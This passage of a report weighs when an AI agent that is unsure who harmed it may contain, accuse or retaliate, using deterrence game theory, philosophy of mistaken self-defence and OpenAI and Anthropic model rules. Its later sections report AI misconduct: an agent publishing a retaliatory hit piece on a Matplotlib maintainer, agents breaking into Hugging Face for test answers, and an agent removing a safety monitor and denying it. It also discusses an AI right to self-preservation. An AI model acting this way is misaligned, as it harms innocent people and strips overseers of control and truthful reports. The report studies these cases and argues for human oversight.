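The model also predicts whom a forger will imitate. Other things being equal, the best party to imitate is one that attacks often, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy. When the evidence points to such a party, the defender has good reason to believe it and therefore suspects the forger less. Russia's choice of North Korean and Iranian disguises fits this prediction.

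Baliga and colleagues find that giving a defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, while giving it a weaker one can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use the weaker option where it would otherwise have used the stronger. This problem arises only if the defender would have used the stronger option. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of a supplier's guilt but needs to be 90% sure before it publicly accuses anyone. With no milder option, it would do nothing to the supplier. If it can suspend the supplier's access for a week, the supplier faces a penalty it would otherwise have avoided.

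### Deciding the policy in advance

So far, the defender has chosen its response after each attack, when it is too late to prevent the attack. If it can commit to a policy beforehand, it can also consider how that policy will affect attackers. Baliga and colleagues prove that if the defender commits to the best policy, each attacker will attack no more often than it would without the commitment, and usually less often. The defender must retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but it may be better to retaliate less after others.

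Their example has one attacker, who has an opportunity half the time. Its gain from attacking is either small (0.25) or large (1), with equal probability. A clear clue appears after half of all attacks, but also one time in six when there was no attack. An ambiguous clue appears one time in three whether or not there was an attack. The results, including the rates of mistakes that follow from these figures, are:

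| | Decides after each attack | Commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in each period | 50% | 25% |
| Retaliates after the ambiguous clue | 50% of the time | Never |
| Retaliates after the clear clue | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Chance of wrongful retaliation in each period | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Share of retaliation that is wrongful | 37.5% | 50% |

The defender loses no deterrence by not retaliating after the ambiguous clue, because a potential attacker is equally likely to face retaliation then whether or not it attacks. Retaliating more often after the clear clue halves the number of attacks, because attacks with small gains are no longer worthwhile.

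In theory, a defender can ignore ambiguous evidence without inviting attacks if it reliably responds to clear evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend this approach to the American government in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*.

The last row of the table shows that once attacks become rarer, half of the retaliation hits a party that did nothing, because a larger share of the clear clues are false alarms. The defender has to carry out some of this retaliation even though it expects to lose by it, because otherwise attackers would stop believing the threat. The model also counts only the defender's own losses from mistakes. A firm that counted an innocent supplier's losses as well would want to commit to less retaliation, and might accept more attacks in return.

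Advertising one's ability to retaliate is less reliable than committing to a policy. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender who can advertise that ability but cannot prove it. The advertising deters the attacker in some equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), but in another it lures the attacker into attacking more, which benefits the defender.

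### When blame would achieve nothing

A victim may know who attacked it and still have no useful way to respond. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. An attacker is vulnerable if public blame or a counter-attack would hurt it, and the victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

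If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames an attacker that is not vulnerable, it pays C, because it looks powerless or provokes a further attack. Staying silent costs it n, for example through public anger at its inaction. Let v be the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. The victim should assign blame when

v × g − (1 − v) × C > −n

which gives the threshold

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

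If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim should blame the attacker when v is above 0.5. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 0.3, just as pressure to name a culprit lowered the threshold for accusing the supplier.

Unlike the earlier thresholds, this one assumes that the victim has identified the right attacker and concerns whether blame would have any effect. If a firm is 70% sure its supplier is guilty, and 80% sure that blame would hurt a guilty supplier, blaming the supplier has only a 56% chance of hurting a guilty party. It also has a 30% chance of harming an innocent one, which the blame game leaves out.

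Tolerating an attack is rational in two situations. In the first, the victim is unsure whether the attacker is vulnerable, and v is below the threshold. In the second, the victim knows that the attacker is not vulnerable, and staying silent does the victim less harm than futile blame. Edwards and colleagues think Syria was in the second situation after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who had done it but did not immediately acknowledge the attack, because accusing Israel and then doing nothing would have made Syria look weak. Japan similarly avoided accusing China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a fishing boat captain. By contrast, the United States publicly blamed Russia for the hacking during the 2016 election as public pressure to respond grew, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

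In this model, an attacker that is not vulnerable attacks regardless of what the victim does, so restraint matters only if the attacker is vulnerable. A vulnerable attacker stays away if it thinks the chance that the victim knows enough to respond effectively is greater than its gain from the attack divided by its loss from blame. In the example of the deleted records, the gain is 3 and the loss is 10, so the chance must be above 30%.

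Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and does better by reducing what attackers gain or increasing what they lose. They may be too pessimistic about defence. They say stronger defences will not deter an attacker that is not vulnerable, but in their model an attack takes no resources, so even a tiny gain justifies one. Real attackers spend time and money, and many will give up if a firm's repairs make success unlikely enough.

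The blame game also shows how an accident can start a conflict. If a third party attacks the victim, or something breaks by itself, the victim may blame an innocent country or firm. The accused party then becomes a victim too and must decide whether to respond. Two parties that would otherwise have left each other alone can end up fighting over something neither of them did.

### Tit for tat when mistakes happen

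The firm and its supplier deal with each other every day, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier behaviour. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

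Tit for tat is a simple strategy for this game. The player cooperates in the first round, then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Two players who use it and never make mistakes will always cooperate and get 3 points a round. But suppose one of them, Ana, defects by mistake in the second round against Ben:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
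| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

Each player now punishes the other for the previous punishment, and each averages 2.5 points a round. This continues until one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and get 1 point a round until the next mistake.

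If mistakes are rare and equally likely in either direction, the players spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns to defect. Their average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25 points a round. Making mistakes rarer does not raise the long-run average, because each stretch of defection then lasts longer too.

Neither player is unreasonable, and each retaliates only when the other has actually defected. The losses come from treating a mistake as deliberate. Two AI agents that followed this rule could turn one failed data transfer into a long dispute between their firms.

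### Generosity and contrition

Generous tit for tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after the other player has defected. With these payoffs, a player can forgive one defection in three. A player that defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the other player punishes it in the next round, it loses 3, because it gets 0 instead of 3. If the other player punishes two defections in three, the expected loss is 2, which cancels out the gain. If the other player forgave more often, defecting occasionally would raise a player's score.

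After a mistake, two generous players retaliate only twice on average before one forgives and they cooperate again. If mistakes are rare, their long-run average payoff is close to 3.

In contrite tit for tat, a player that defects without good reason does not strike back when the other player punishes it. If Ana defects by mistake in the second round, Ben punishes her once by defecting in the third while she cooperates, and both cooperate from the fourth.

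Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these strategies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. They found that the generous version was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Once the other players had adapted, the contrite version was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

Those mistakes were errors in carrying out a decision. An agent that is unsure who harmed it has a harder problem, because it may mistake what the other party did. Suppose Ana cooperates but Ben wrongly believes she defected, so he punishes her. Ana knows she did nothing wrong, so she regards his punishment as an unprovoked defection and punishes him in return. Ben now thinks Ana has defected again. Generosity can end this quarrel, but contrition can't, because both of them believe they are in the right.

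An AI agent can use both methods. If its own logs show that it caused a problem, it can tell the other party and accept a reasonable penalty. If it only suspects that the other party caused one, it can let some incidents go unpunished.

### How people play when moves can go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports an experiment on what people do in this situation. In it, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing with the same partner. The computer reversed one move in eight in most sessions, and one in 16 or none in the others. Players learned when it had changed their own move, but never whether it had changed their partner's.

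The comparison between error rates used a game in which cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 8:

| Moves reversed | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient when a defection might have been a mistake, and many said afterwards that they had given their partners the benefit of the doubt. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before they responded. With an error rate of one in eight, a partner who always means to cooperate will seem to defect one time in eight, but will seem to defect in both of two given consecutive rounds only one time in 64. A player who waits for a second defection therefore gets much better evidence but risks one more loss.

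Patient strategies also earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would do against the mix of strategies people had used. At the one in eight error rate, the most profitable strategy in use was to defect only after two defections in a row. Ordinary tit for tat earned about 2% less, defecting permanently after one defection earned 19% less, and always defecting earned 29% less.

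But this depended on how much cooperation was worth, and patience is a poor policy towards someone who has little to gain from the relationship. When cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the partner got only 3, always defecting earned the most, more than twice as much as waiting for two defections.

Patient players could also be exploited, though only for a small gain. In the game with the largest benefit from cooperation, a player that defected in the first round and then waited for two defections before responding would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy in use. When cooperating cost 2 and gave the partner 4, the best exploitative strategy beat the best cooperative one by about 5%. Hardly anyone tried these strategies, but an attacker that could test thousands of approaches might well find them.

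According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, another team successfully replicated the experiment in 2016. The players in both experiments were people, and language models may play differently.

### Punishing an interest without naming a culprit

Blagden argues that deterrence doesn't require finding the attacker, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. An attacker that wants to change its victim's behaviour has to make clear what change it wants, and this reveals something it values. The victim can then threaten that interest without knowing who the attacker is. If a NATO country attacked Russia anonymously, for example, Russia could threaten something all NATO countries value. The guilty country would suffer along with the rest if Russia carried out the threat, so the threat could deter it.

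*Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) describes real attacks of this kind, in which states and other groups attack their opponents to show resolve in a dispute without claiming responsibility. Blagden's main example is Stuxnet. Once Iran knew about the worm, it could infer that the attacker was the United States, Israel or one of their allies, all of which cared about the security of America's partners in the Middle East. But he thinks Iran lacked the military strength to threaten that interest convincingly.

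The obvious objection to Blagden's approach is that it deliberately punishes the innocent. If a dozen countries share an interest and one of them attacked, punishing them all makes eleven suffer for something they did not do. Blagden accepts that his approach could harm innocent states and civilians, and that attackers may not believe the threat for that reason. He therefore prefers strong defences.

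Blagden concedes other limits too. People who hack for fun or money reveal no political interest that a victim could threaten. A third party could stage an attack that seems to serve somebody else's goals, and a victim might mistake an accident for an attack. Blagden replies that in the last two cases, an innocent party can give up whatever it appears to have gained. This is a useful test, although a guilty party could also pass it if it thought the sacrifice was worthwhile.

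A gentler version of the idea would suit an AI agent better. Suppose the two firms were arguing over a refund, and the deleted records showed that the supplier had delivered late. The agent could restore the records from a backup, or propose that both firms settle the dispute using the delivery company's records. Whoever deleted the originals would then gain nothing, and an innocent supplier would still get everything it was entitled to. Because this reduces the attacker's gain instead of adding a penalty, the agent can do it without knowing who the attacker was.

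### Which of these situations is an AI agent in?

The repeated game fits an agent that deals regularly with a known supplier or customer, where each loss is small and both sides benefit from continuing. It fits poorly when a single incident can do permanent damage. Waiting for a second defection makes sense if a data delivery arrives late, but not if an intruder may be copying the firm's salary records.

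The game also allows only one response, defection, which protects the player from further losses and punishes the partner at the same time. An agent can protect itself without punishing. After the first incident, it can remove the supplier's permission to delete records, which limits further losses, and still give the supplier the benefit of the doubt about what happened.

The model of Baliga and colleagues is closer to the agent's situation when attackers are numerous and hard to identify. Committing to a policy is in some ways easier for a software agent, because its operator can fix and publish the rules in advance. But attackers can test the agent repeatedly until they learn which evidence makes it respond, then stay just below that level or forge the evidence to make it attack somebody else.

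In the model, retaliation benefits the defender, but an ordinary firm has few lawful ways to retaliate. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, notes that private companies can help with technical attribution but that only governments can impose legal and economic sanctions. If a firm gains nothing from retaliating, y is zero and the threshold is 1, so its agent should never retaliate. The agent may instead contribute most to deterrence by preserving good evidence for someone who can lawfully act on it.

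An attacker must also be able to respond to threats. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and nothing suggests that they weighed the risk of retaliation, though their developer could. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar case in which Israel warned in 2008 that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, responsible for rockets fired by another group there. Hamas then usually tried to restrain that group. Holding an operator responsible for its agents gives it a reason to control them, but this doesn't help if the operator has no control, for instance because someone has stolen the agent's login.

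The blame game suggests why punishing the agent's account is often pointless. An operator who can open a new account in a few minutes is not meaningfully vulnerable to losing the old one. Closing the account may still be sensible containment, but it will deter the operator only if a new account is expensive or a good reputation takes time to rebuild.

All these models also leave out what happens after a mistake, when the innocent party may retaliate. Baliga and colleagues speculate that poor attribution could sometimes limit the damage, because a party that can't tell who hit it may not hit back. But if the firm's agent publicly accuses a supplier, the supplier knows who accused it.

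## Should an AI agent ever retaliate on its own judgement?

An AI agent that follows a flat rule never punishes anyone. It contains the harm, records what happened and reports it to people, who decide whether to punish anyone. An agent that follows a threshold rule may act against a suspect on its own judgement when the evidence is strong enough for the stakes. In the deleted-records example, it could publicly accuse the supplier once the probability of guilt passed 0.9.

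The two rules often lead to the same action. When the agent is 70% sure, it accuses nobody under either rule. When it is 95% sure, it makes the accusation itself under the threshold rule but sends the evidence to a manager under the flat rule. If the manager agrees the next morning and makes the accusation, the flat rule has delayed it by one night.

Even under a flat rule against retaliation, an agent needs thresholds for containment that can hurt an innocent party, such as suspending the supplier's access. The disagreement is only about steps meant to punish the suspect.

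### The case for the flat rule

The agent has only the logs and its instructions, so it may not know that a director told the supplier over the phone to clear out old records. Suppose the agent leaves that explanation off its list and concludes that the supplier is 95% likely to be guilty. If there is a 10% chance that someone at the firm approved the deletion, the figure should be about 86%, which is below the threshold. A manager may not know about the call either, but she can ask around the office. Strictly, this is an argument for asking first, and it applies less to an agent that can question the directors itself.

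An attacker can also deceive the agent, and the threshold rule gives attackers more reason to try. Suppose a competitor would gain 10 units if the firm publicly accused the supplier, and must spend 1 unit to plant the evidence. If the agent acts alone and the forgery has a 40% chance of fooling it, the competitor can expect to gain 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units. If a manager phones the supplier before deciding, and that cuts the chance to 5%, the competitor can expect to lose 0.5 units and has no reason to try.

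However sure an agent is about who harmed it, it has no authority to punish on its own judgement. It uses its principal's money and reputation, so it has only the authority that its principal has given it. Similarly, a night watchman who sees a man break a window may lock the doors, keep the camera footage and call the police, but he may not fine the man. People who hold no office do punish each other, for instance by taking their business elsewhere, but they are acting for themselves. More accurate models would weaken the arguments about partial knowledge and deception, but not this argument about authority.

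The agent may also be overconfident. If its estimate of 0.95 is accurate, an accusation is worth 1, but if the true probability is 0.75, an accusation is worth −3. If the chance of such overconfidence is r, accusing is worth 1 − 4r on average, so it beats staying silent only if r is below 25%. There is little reason to assume r is that low, since the coding agents overestimated how many repairs worked.

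*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation. But it favours a rule in three circumstances: when errors would be so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Retaliating against a suspect who may be innocent seems to meet all three.

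### The same mistake in twenty firms

Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Suppose twenty firms buy from the same supplier, and a forger plants the same false evidence in each firm's records. Each firm's investigator has a 5% chance of believing it.

If the investigators make their mistakes independently, on average one of the twenty will accuse the supplier, and the chance that more than half do is less than one in a billion. If they are copies of one AI model that always reach the same conclusion, the average is still one, but there is a 95% chance that none of them accuses the supplier and a 5% chance that all twenty do.

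Losing one customer does the supplier 12 units of harm. Losing all twenty might bankrupt it, which we can suppose does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm to the supplier is then 12 with independent investigators and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 with copies. The harm of bankruptcy, divided among the twenty accusations, is 1,000 / 20 = 50 units each. Adding the firm's own loss of 6 raises C, the harm of a mistaken accusation, from 18 to 56, and the threshold from 0.9 to 56/58, or about 0.97. The agent could not calculate this from its own case alone, because it would need to know how many copies had seen the same evidence.

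The firms would also find it harder to notice the mistake. If one firm accuses the supplier and the other nineteen, having seen similar evidence, do not, someone will probably ask why. Twenty matching accusations would seem to confirm each other, though together they contain no more information than one.

In practice, copies of an AI agent do not always agree, since they see different records and a language model's answers vary from run to run. People are not fully independent either, because they read the same reports and buy the same security tools. One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer can correct every copy once it finds the fault. But a correction does not help a supplier that has already gone bankrupt, which is a reason to limit copies to steps that the firms can reverse.

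The supplier's agent may also run on the same model as the firm's agent. If that model tends to mistake a failed data transfer for sabotage, each agent may blame the other for the same failure.

### No time to ask

The main practical objection to the flat rule is that attacks can now happen faster than people can respond. An intruder may copy a database before a manager can answer the phone. This is a good reason to let the agent block traffic, replace credentials and isolate machines without asking, but not to let it punish anyone, because a public accusation does nearly as much good a day or two later.

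The need to act quickly is a reason to counter-attack only when nothing else would stop the harm, such as when stolen data is passing through someone else's computer. But an ordinary firm cannot lawfully break into that computer.

Attackers can exploit an agent that they know will never retaliate. But deterrence depends on whether attackers expect a penalty, and someone other than the agent can impose it. The objection is strongest when the people who receive the agent's reports don't act on them, because attackers then go unpunished. Attackers can also exploit an agent that retaliates once its suspicion passes a threshold, by staying just below the threshold or pushing somebody else above it.

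People also misjudge suspects, as American investigators did when they first suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case. Suppose an overconfident agent refers 100 suppliers to a manager, and 75 are guilty. Accusing them all would be worth 75 × 2 − 25 × 18 = −300. If the manager clears 15 of the 25 innocent suppliers, and wrongly clears 5 guilty ones, the result improves to 70 × 2 − 10 × 18 = −40. She prevents most of the damage, but the firm would still do better to accuse nobody. She would need to clear at least 18 innocent suppliers for the accusations to be worthwhile.

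A manager who approves everything offers no protection. OpenAI (2025) warned in the October version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming every request. An agent that follows the flat rule should therefore refer few cases to its manager, and present the best evidence of the suspect's innocence along with the evidence of guilt.

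Agents may one day judge suspects measurably better than managers do. The argument from human error would then favour the threshold rule, and the case for the flat rule would depend mainly on the arguments about authority and copies.

### Permission given in advance

A principal can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. The firm might give its agent a list like this:

| Response | When the agent may act alone | Limits |
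|---|---|---|
| Copy logs or isolate a machine | At any sign of an intrusion | Only on the firm's own network |
| Suspend the supplier's access | When the supplier is more than 15% likely to be responsible | Lapses after a week; the agent tells a manager at once |
| End the contract | Never | A manager decides after hearing from the supplier |
| Accuse the supplier publicly | Never | The directors decide, with a lawyer |
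| Break into the supplier's computers | Never | Nobody at the firm may approve it |

The 15% threshold comes from the usual formula. If suspending an innocent supplier for a week does 0.7 units of harm, and suspending a guilty one prevents 4 units of damage, the threshold is 0.7/(0.7 + 4), or about 15%.

This list combines a threshold rule for containment with a flat rule for punishment. It mostly answers the objection about speed, because the agent can take every urgent step without waiting for a person.

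A bolder firm might also delegate punishment by telling the agent to end any supplier's contract when the probability of guilt reaches 0.95. If the contract allows this, the agent has the authority to do it. But the firm has then decided the case without examining it, and nobody has heard the supplier's side. An automatic penalty is easier to defend if the supplier agreed to it beforehand and it depends on a plain fact. For example, a contract may allow a 5% deduction for late delivery, which the agent can apply without judging whether anyone meant harm.

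A principal cannot pass on authority that it does not have. If the law forbids a firm to break into other people's computers, the firm cannot make a break-in lawful by telling its agent to carry it out.

No list will cover every case. When something unexpected happens and nobody answers, the agent could use the mildest listed response that would stop the harm while it keeps trying to reach someone.

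### Defence and punishment

Defence against a present threat, like containment, does not always require the target to be guilty. In Lin's example, a crime group controls Karen's computer. The firm may block traffic from that computer even though Karen has done nothing wrong, but to punish her it would need proof that she was to blame.

Some responses both defend and punish. Ending a suspected supplier's contract, for example, removes its access to records but also costs it income. To tell whether a step is partly punishment, the agent can ask whether it would still take it after learning that the attack was over and could not happen again. If it would, the step is at least partly punishment, and the agent should leave it to people. The agent should also leave to people any retaliation meant to discourage other attackers, because it works by hurting the suspect and so needs proof of guilt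 as much as punishment does.

### When a reasonable defender is wrong

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, describes a man whose car breaks down in a remote area on a stormy night. He knocks at the nearest house to ask for help, unaware that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. The resident mistakes him for the murderer and tries to kill him. The case raises the question of whether a defender who makes a reasonable mistake wrongs his victim.

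McMahan thinks the visitor may fight back when the resident mistakenly attacks him. The resident is not to blame for his mistake, but he is responsible for the threat because he chose to attack, and the visitor has done nothing to lose his right not to be attacked. On this view, anyone who uses force on uncertain evidence takes a gamble, and it is fairer for him to bear the loss than for his victim to. By the same reasoning, a firm whose agent wrongly cuts off a supplier would owe the supplier compensation, even if the evidence had looked excellent. A similar rule applies to states that take countermeasures against the wrong party.

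The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that such slight responsibility is not enough to decide who should suffer when neither side is at fault. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), he argues that killing an innocent person is worse, other things being equal, if the killer had more reason to think the victim might be innocent. If this applies to lesser harms, an agent that ruins an innocent supplier when it is 60% sure the supplier is guilty does a greater wrong than one that does so when it is 95% sure, although the supplier loses the same amount.

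Renée Bolinger takes a more lenient view in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021), arguing that some reasonable mistakes do not violate the victim's rights. We all run some risk of being hurt by an attacker or by a mistaken defender, and a rule that restrains defenders reduces the second risk but increases the first. Bolinger thinks people are entitled to a fair division of these risks, and that a shared convention about which behaviour signals a threat can help provide it. Pointing a realistic toy gun at a stranger, for instance, is a signal that innocent people can easily avoid giving.

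Such a convention has to be fair to innocent people. *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (Bolinger, 2017) examines how racial bias affects defensive harm. If defenders may treat someone's race as a sign of danger, innocent members of that group face an extra risk they cannot avoid. An AI agent that suspected another agent because of the country its model came from would create a similar problem.

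A fairer rule would rely on behaviour that an honest party can control. The firm could tell its suppliers that it will suspend any account that deletes records outside agreed hours. A supplier whose login has been stolen could still break this rule without choosing to, so the response should be no harsher than a short suspension.

These philosophers mostly discuss people who could die within seconds. A firm's agent is usually protecting records or money, and it may have backups and a manager to call, so it has much less excuse for a mistake than the resident did. The firm also chose to use the agent, benefits from it and may be able to insure against its errors. An innocent supplier had no say in that choice, so it seems fair for the firm to bear most of the risk.

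### Could an agent have a right to defend itself?

If an AI agent has interests of its own, someone who corrupts its memory or tries to delete it may wrong the agent as well as its principal. The argument for giving the agent a right of self-defence is that people have this right because they have something to lose, not because of their job. An employer cannot, for example, order a watchman to let a burglar kill him. If survival mattered to an agent the way it does to the watchman, we would need a good reason to deny the agent any right to defend itself.

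One reply is that nobody knows whether any agent has such interests. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. A second reply is that force in self-defence has to be necessary, and an agent's injuries can often be repaired. Its principal may be able to restore its memory from a copy, which nobody can do for the watchman.

A more serious objection is that an agent with a right to defend itself could misjudge who is threatening it. Developers sometimes need to stop an agent or change its values because something has gone wrong, and an agent with faulty values might treat this as an attack. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI therefore listed self-preservation and evading shutdown among the goals its models must not adopt. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning.

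A supporter of the right could accept all this and still argue that an agent may defend itself against outsiders, for example by disconnecting from anyone who is tampering with its memory. The agent's principal would normally want it to do that anyway. But self-defence would not extend to retaliation. A man may push a mugger away, but he may not go to the mugger's house the next day and damage his property. If agents do have interests, the more important consequence may be that people owe them protection and a way to report mistreatment.

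### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked, or to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people. These two limits would rule out much of the worst retaliation, including many false public accusations. They also want Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties as well as the instructions of its principals. A suspected supplier is a third party, so Claude should count the supplier's losses as well as the firm's. Claude should also basically never lie to anyone it deals with, so it should not invent a witness to trick a suspect into confessing.

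Anthropic gives human oversight priority over Claude's broader ethical principles because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken views or harmful values. Even if Claude concluded that justice required it to punish somebody, it would have to stop when a person with the proper authority told it to. But Askell and colleagues also write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so a model that merely watched an intruder delete records would not meet their standard.

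OpenAI's October 2025 rules came closer to an explicit flat rule. OpenAI told its models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal, and gave vigilantism as an example. A model and its user had to share a clear understanding of what the model was allowed to do, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to ask. The model had to stay within those limits even if exceeding them seemed to be in the user's interest. Hacking and deception required explicit authorisation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares this arrangement to a consultant's agreed scope of work.

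The same rules told models to prefer easily reversible actions and to limit disruption to people other than the user. By default, a tool's output or a quoted message had no authority over the model, so it could consider another agent's accusation without having to act on it. In one example, a page on a company's internal website contains instructions to turn off a security check and give outsiders administrative access. The model should tell the user that someone may have tampered with the page and ask before changing anything, but it does not need to find out who was responsible.

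OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar overall. Several of the points he describes affect retaliation:

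- Models should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not hack a suspect may not ask another agent to do it.
- Models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should report disagreements and any evidence that somebody has compromised the oversight.
- Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.
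- Controlling side effects used to be a "root" principle, which nobody could override. A user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, thought it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

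Neither company states how sure a model should be before it acts against a suspect. Both sets of rules seem to allow a model to suspend a supplier's access, because that is reversible, but they do not specify how much business an innocent supplier may lose as a result. It is also unclear when a harm becomes severe, since losing one contract may barely affect a large supplier but put a small one out of business.

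Suppose the firm's owner is angry and tells the agent to ignore the side effects and end the supplier's contract tonight. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as being that the model should warn people about a foolish decision but let them make it. That is reasonable when the person deciding bears the loss, but here the supplier would bear most of it.

The principal may also be impossible to reach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This gives the agent some room to act when it can't reach its principal, but it does not establish how much.

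Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show how the model should handle difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one in which an agent that automatically pays bills notices that the bank details on a bill have changed, and asks the user before paying. The agent does not have to decide whether this is fraud, a typing error or a new bank account, because asking takes almost no effort. In a harder version, the agent could not reach the user, and the sender would stop delivering to a hospital unless the money arrived by midnight.

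## How do current AI agents behave when they are wronged?

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent had offered a small change to make the code run faster, and Shambaugh had turned it down. Willison, who wrote about the case on 12 February, reports that the agent responded with a link to the post.

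The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. It alleged that he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom".

The agent knew who had rejected its code but guessed at the reason. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code to spare its volunteers extra work. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

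The agent was right that being an AI had counted against it. But a jealous maintainer and one following the project's rules would both have rejected the code, so the rejection was almost no evidence for either motive. The task was also labeled "Good first issue", which supported the explanation that Shambaugh was following the rules. The agent could have asked him for his reasons before accusing him.

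The accusation was hard to undo. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account.

### What the operator had told it

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up an AI agent on their own computer and define its personality in a text file. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

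By the operator's account, which Shambaugh quotes, most messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. After the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator told it only "you should act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

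The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and not let people or other AIs bully it. The agent was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but the next line was "Everything else is fair game." The file didn't instruct the agent to attack anyone, but it also didn't distinguish answering a critic from punishing one. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of these instructions itself. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

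Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations:

- **The agent acted without instruction or approval (75%).** It researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have done. The style and even the apostrophes differ from those in the operator's own statement.
- **The operator ordered or approved the attack (20%).** Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the personality file may be invented.
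- **A person wrote the post while pretending to be an AI (5%).** No agent was known to have made such an attack before.

According to Shambaugh, activity records show that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody had told the program to attack, because the operator could have given that instruction in one short message.

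The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours, but it left the attack online and continued to submit code to other projects. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background, but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, to keep the account as a public record.

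### METR's catalogue of incidents

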